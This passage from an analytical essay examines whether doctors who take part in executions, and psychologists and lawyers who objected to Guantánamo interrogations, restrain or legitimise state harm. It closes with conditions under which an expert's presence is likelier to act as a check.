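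Mike Weaver, an American anaesthetist quoted by The BMJ, said that an execution is outside medicine because there is no patient and no consent. Other critics focus more on how a doctor's presence helps the state. Clark (2006), in *Physician Participation in Executions*, argues that states use doctors to make executions more palatable and to stop courts from finding them "cruel and unusual". According to Bioethics Today's *Doctors and the death penalty*, three editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote in 2008 that states had enlisted medical professionals to give executions "apparent moral legitimacy". The American Medical Association told the Supreme Court that the medical appearance of lethal injection is a delusion that makes it easier to end a life (*AMA to Supreme Court*).

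A medical journal article reproduced in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection and Physicians* suggests that the states adopted lethal injection merely to replace other methods, without intending to involve doctors. But the California judge treated the anaesthetist as the remedy for a method that might otherwise be unconstitutional. A doctor who agreed to attend would have spared one prisoner pain and also helped the state keep the method, whatever the state had first intended.

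A doctor who had certified the deaths of executed prisoners told Human Rights Watch that without doctors and nurses, "I don't think [lethal injection] could be competently or predictably done." Supporters of medical participation can cite this remark because it implies that doctors reduce the suffering, and opponents can cite it because it implies that states depend on doctors.

Tennessee's attempt to execute Tony Carruthers on 21 May 2026 showed what can happen with a less qualified substitute. Staff placed one intravenous line but could not find a vein for the backup their protocol required. An attempt to put a central line in his chest also failed. The state called off the execution and the governor gave him a year's reprieve, according to the Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Grants Temporary Reprieve for Tony Von Carruthers* (2026). According to Nashville Scene, the doctor overseeing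 the execution had testified in 2025 that he had not placed a central line since leaving emergency medicine in 2013. A critic quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Questions raised about the doctor who was overseeing Tony Carruthers' execution* said states have to "scrape the bottom of the barrel" for such staff. A more qualified doctor might have spared Carruthers the failed attempts, but would also have enabled the state to kill him.

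Since 2009, states have halted the executions of six other prisoners because staff could not place an intravenous line, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. One was in Idaho, where a medical team tried eight times in 2024. The governor then signed a law making the firing squad, which needs less medical skill, the state's main method. If doctors refuse to take part in executions, a state may switch to another method.

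The medical association's ban on doctors taking part has not kept the number of executions down. Executions rose from 25 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, mainly because of Florida, according to The Washington Times (2026). States need only a few willing doctors, and many states keep those doctors' names secret. The association cannot take away a doctor's licence, but a state board can, which may explain why the North Carolina board's warning had more effect.

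Denno (2019), in *Physician Participation in Lethal Injection*, argues that the gap between the ban on doctors taking part in executions and what doctors do already damages the profession's credibility. Gawande worried about the damage from taking part, writing that the more willing doctors are to use their abilities against individual people, the more they risk the public's trust (*Med Ethics*, 2006). In September 2026, dozens of Tennessee medical professionals told the governor that clinicians should not help with executions by any method (Sweeney, 2026, *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics*).

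### How Gelles and Mora objected at Guantánamo

Michael Gelles, the psychologist who later served on the American Psychological Association's task force, tried to object from inside. In 2002 he was chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), whose agents questioned prisoners at Guantánamo in order to prosecute them. That November he saw a plan for a coercive interrogation. He and an FBI agent wrote an alternative based on building rapport, but the interrogators' superiors dismissed it. In the National Security Archive interview *Dr. Michael Gelles*, he said his main objection was that he did not believe the techniques worked. He also said he thought some of them were immoral and feared that enemies would use them on captured Americans.

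Gelles took his concerns to the NCIS director, David Brant, who kept his agents away from the coercive interrogations and brought Gelles to see Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. *Statement for the Record* (Mora, 2004) recounts the meeting on 18 December. Gelles warned of "force drift", the tendency of interrogators to conclude that if some force is useful, more would be better. Brant said that his agents would not use abusive techniques even if ordered to.

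Mora had no official responsibility for Guantánamo. The next day the Army's general counsel showed him Rumsfeld's approval of the techniques, and said Army lawyers had tried to stop it and been told not to question it further. On 20 December Mora took his objections to William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel. He pointed out that the approval set no clear limits. It allowed interrogators to deprive a prisoner of light, for instance, but left unclear whether they could do so for a month. He also warned that defence lawyers could call Rumsfeld as a witness and ask about his note on the approval, "Why is standing limited to 4 hours?"

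Mora assumed the approval was an oversight that Haynes would correct. When Mora returned from his Christmas holiday, he learned that the abuse was continuing. He saw Haynes again on 9 January 2003, and on 15 January he delivered a draft memo in which he described most of the harsher techniques as at least cruel and unusual treatment and at worst torture. He told Haynes he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard definitely that the techniques were being suspended. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day.

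Lawyers for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had already made legal arguments like Mora's in November, when they raised serious concerns in writing. Jane Dalton, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began a full review, but she told the Senate Armed Services Committee that she was ordered to stop because Haynes wanted it stopped. Haynes did not recall this. Unlike the other lawyers, Mora could see Haynes in person and had evidence of abuse from the NCIS. He also set a deadline, and his memo, once signed, would have been an official record that Rumsfeld had been warned.

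An introduction to another interview, the National Security Archive's *Alberto Mora*, says he threatened to expose the policy, but his own statement mentions only the threat to sign. Haynes had told him five days before the threat that changes might come within a week, so it may have hastened a decision that was already close.

The suspension did not last. Rumsfeld set up a working group to recommend new rules, and its leaders followed a Justice Department opinion that Mora considered badly wrong. He urged Haynes to shelve the group's report. In April 2003 Rumsfeld approved a milder list of 24 techniques, but he let the commander request more for a particular prisoner if the request described "recommended safeguards". In August Rumsfeld approved a special plan for one prisoner, Mohamedou Ould Slahi, which seems to have included hooding and sensory deprivation. The December approval had meanwhile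 reached Afghanistan, where it continued to influence interrogators after Rumsfeld withdrew it. Some of its techniques spread from there to Iraq.

Mora knew little of this. The NCIS told him that reports of abuse at Guantánamo had stopped, and in June 2003 he congratulated Haynes on a letter that promised humane treatment. He did not learn until May 2004 that the working group had finished its report. In *The Memo*, Mayer (2006) describes the internal effort as thwarted. The effort failed to change the policy as a whole, but the suspension ended the use of harsh techniques on one prisoner, Mohammed al-Khatani, the day it took effect.

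According to minutes published by the Senate committee, the legal adviser at Guantánamo worried at a meeting in October 2002 that the Red Cross might "protest and leave", which would attract bad publicity. A CIA lawyer at the meeting said that when the FBI had withdrawn its people over harsh techniques, the techniques had gone ahead and "proven very helpful". Staff worried about the Red Cross leaving because outsiders would notice, whereas the FBI's withdrawal had not stopped the techniques.

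### When an expert's presence is likelier to restrain

An expert can check several conditions before agreeing to take part, and an investigator can check them afterwards. The conditions come from a few cases, and nobody has tested how well they predict restraint.

An expert who takes part should have the power to stop the activity for any serious reason, without the consent of the person running it. The best evidence that she has this power is a past occasion when somebody used it and the activity did not simply resume. CIA doctors could object on medical grounds, which did not cover suffering that a prisoner could survive. The argument against requiring this power is that a real veto makes an activity easier to approve, as the CIA's lawyers showed when they cited the doctors' power to stop interrogations.

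It also helps if experts are paid by, and report to, someone other than the people they advise. An investigator can find out who could dismiss an expert and who received the expert's advice. Gelles reported to the NCIS, while Burney worked for the command that wanted harsher techniques. But an independent expert may see less of what happens. Gelles never witnessed the abuse. He learned of it from colleagues on the base and from interrogation logs, which an outsider might not have been able to read.

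An expert who is free to disclose what she sees can still have some influence after her superiors overrule her. She has that freedom if she could tell a court, a legislature or the press without risking her career or prosecution. Members of Axon's ethics board had it when they resigned publicly. But people hide things from a witness who may talk. At an October meeting, the legal adviser at Guantánamo suggested curbing "the harsher operations" while the Red Cross was there.

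Limits work better if the institution sets them before it is under pressure for results. They should be specific enough that a supporter and an opponent of the activity would agree on whether someone had broken them. Anthropic's red lines were in place before its dispute with the Pentagon, whereas Rumsfeld's approval had no clear boundary. Yet people can also read a precise limit as permission to go that far, and a commander may start to treat the maximum as normal.

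The institution should not be able to cite the expert's approval as legal cover. Her terms could state that her presence is not evidence that the activity is lawful, and an investigator could check whether the institution's lawyers relied on it anyway. However, a court has little reason to require a safeguard it cannot rely on. The California judge, for example, ordered the state to bring in an anaesthetist because the anaesthetist's presence might make the execution lawful.

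Finally, somebody should count total use, including how many people the activity affects, and publish the number alongside the harm per use. The expert could decide in advance how much growth would make her leave. However, a count does not show what caused a change. Executions nearly doubled in 2025, mainly because of Florida. A doctor in another state who had promised to stop if the national total rose would have left for a reason unrelated to her own work.
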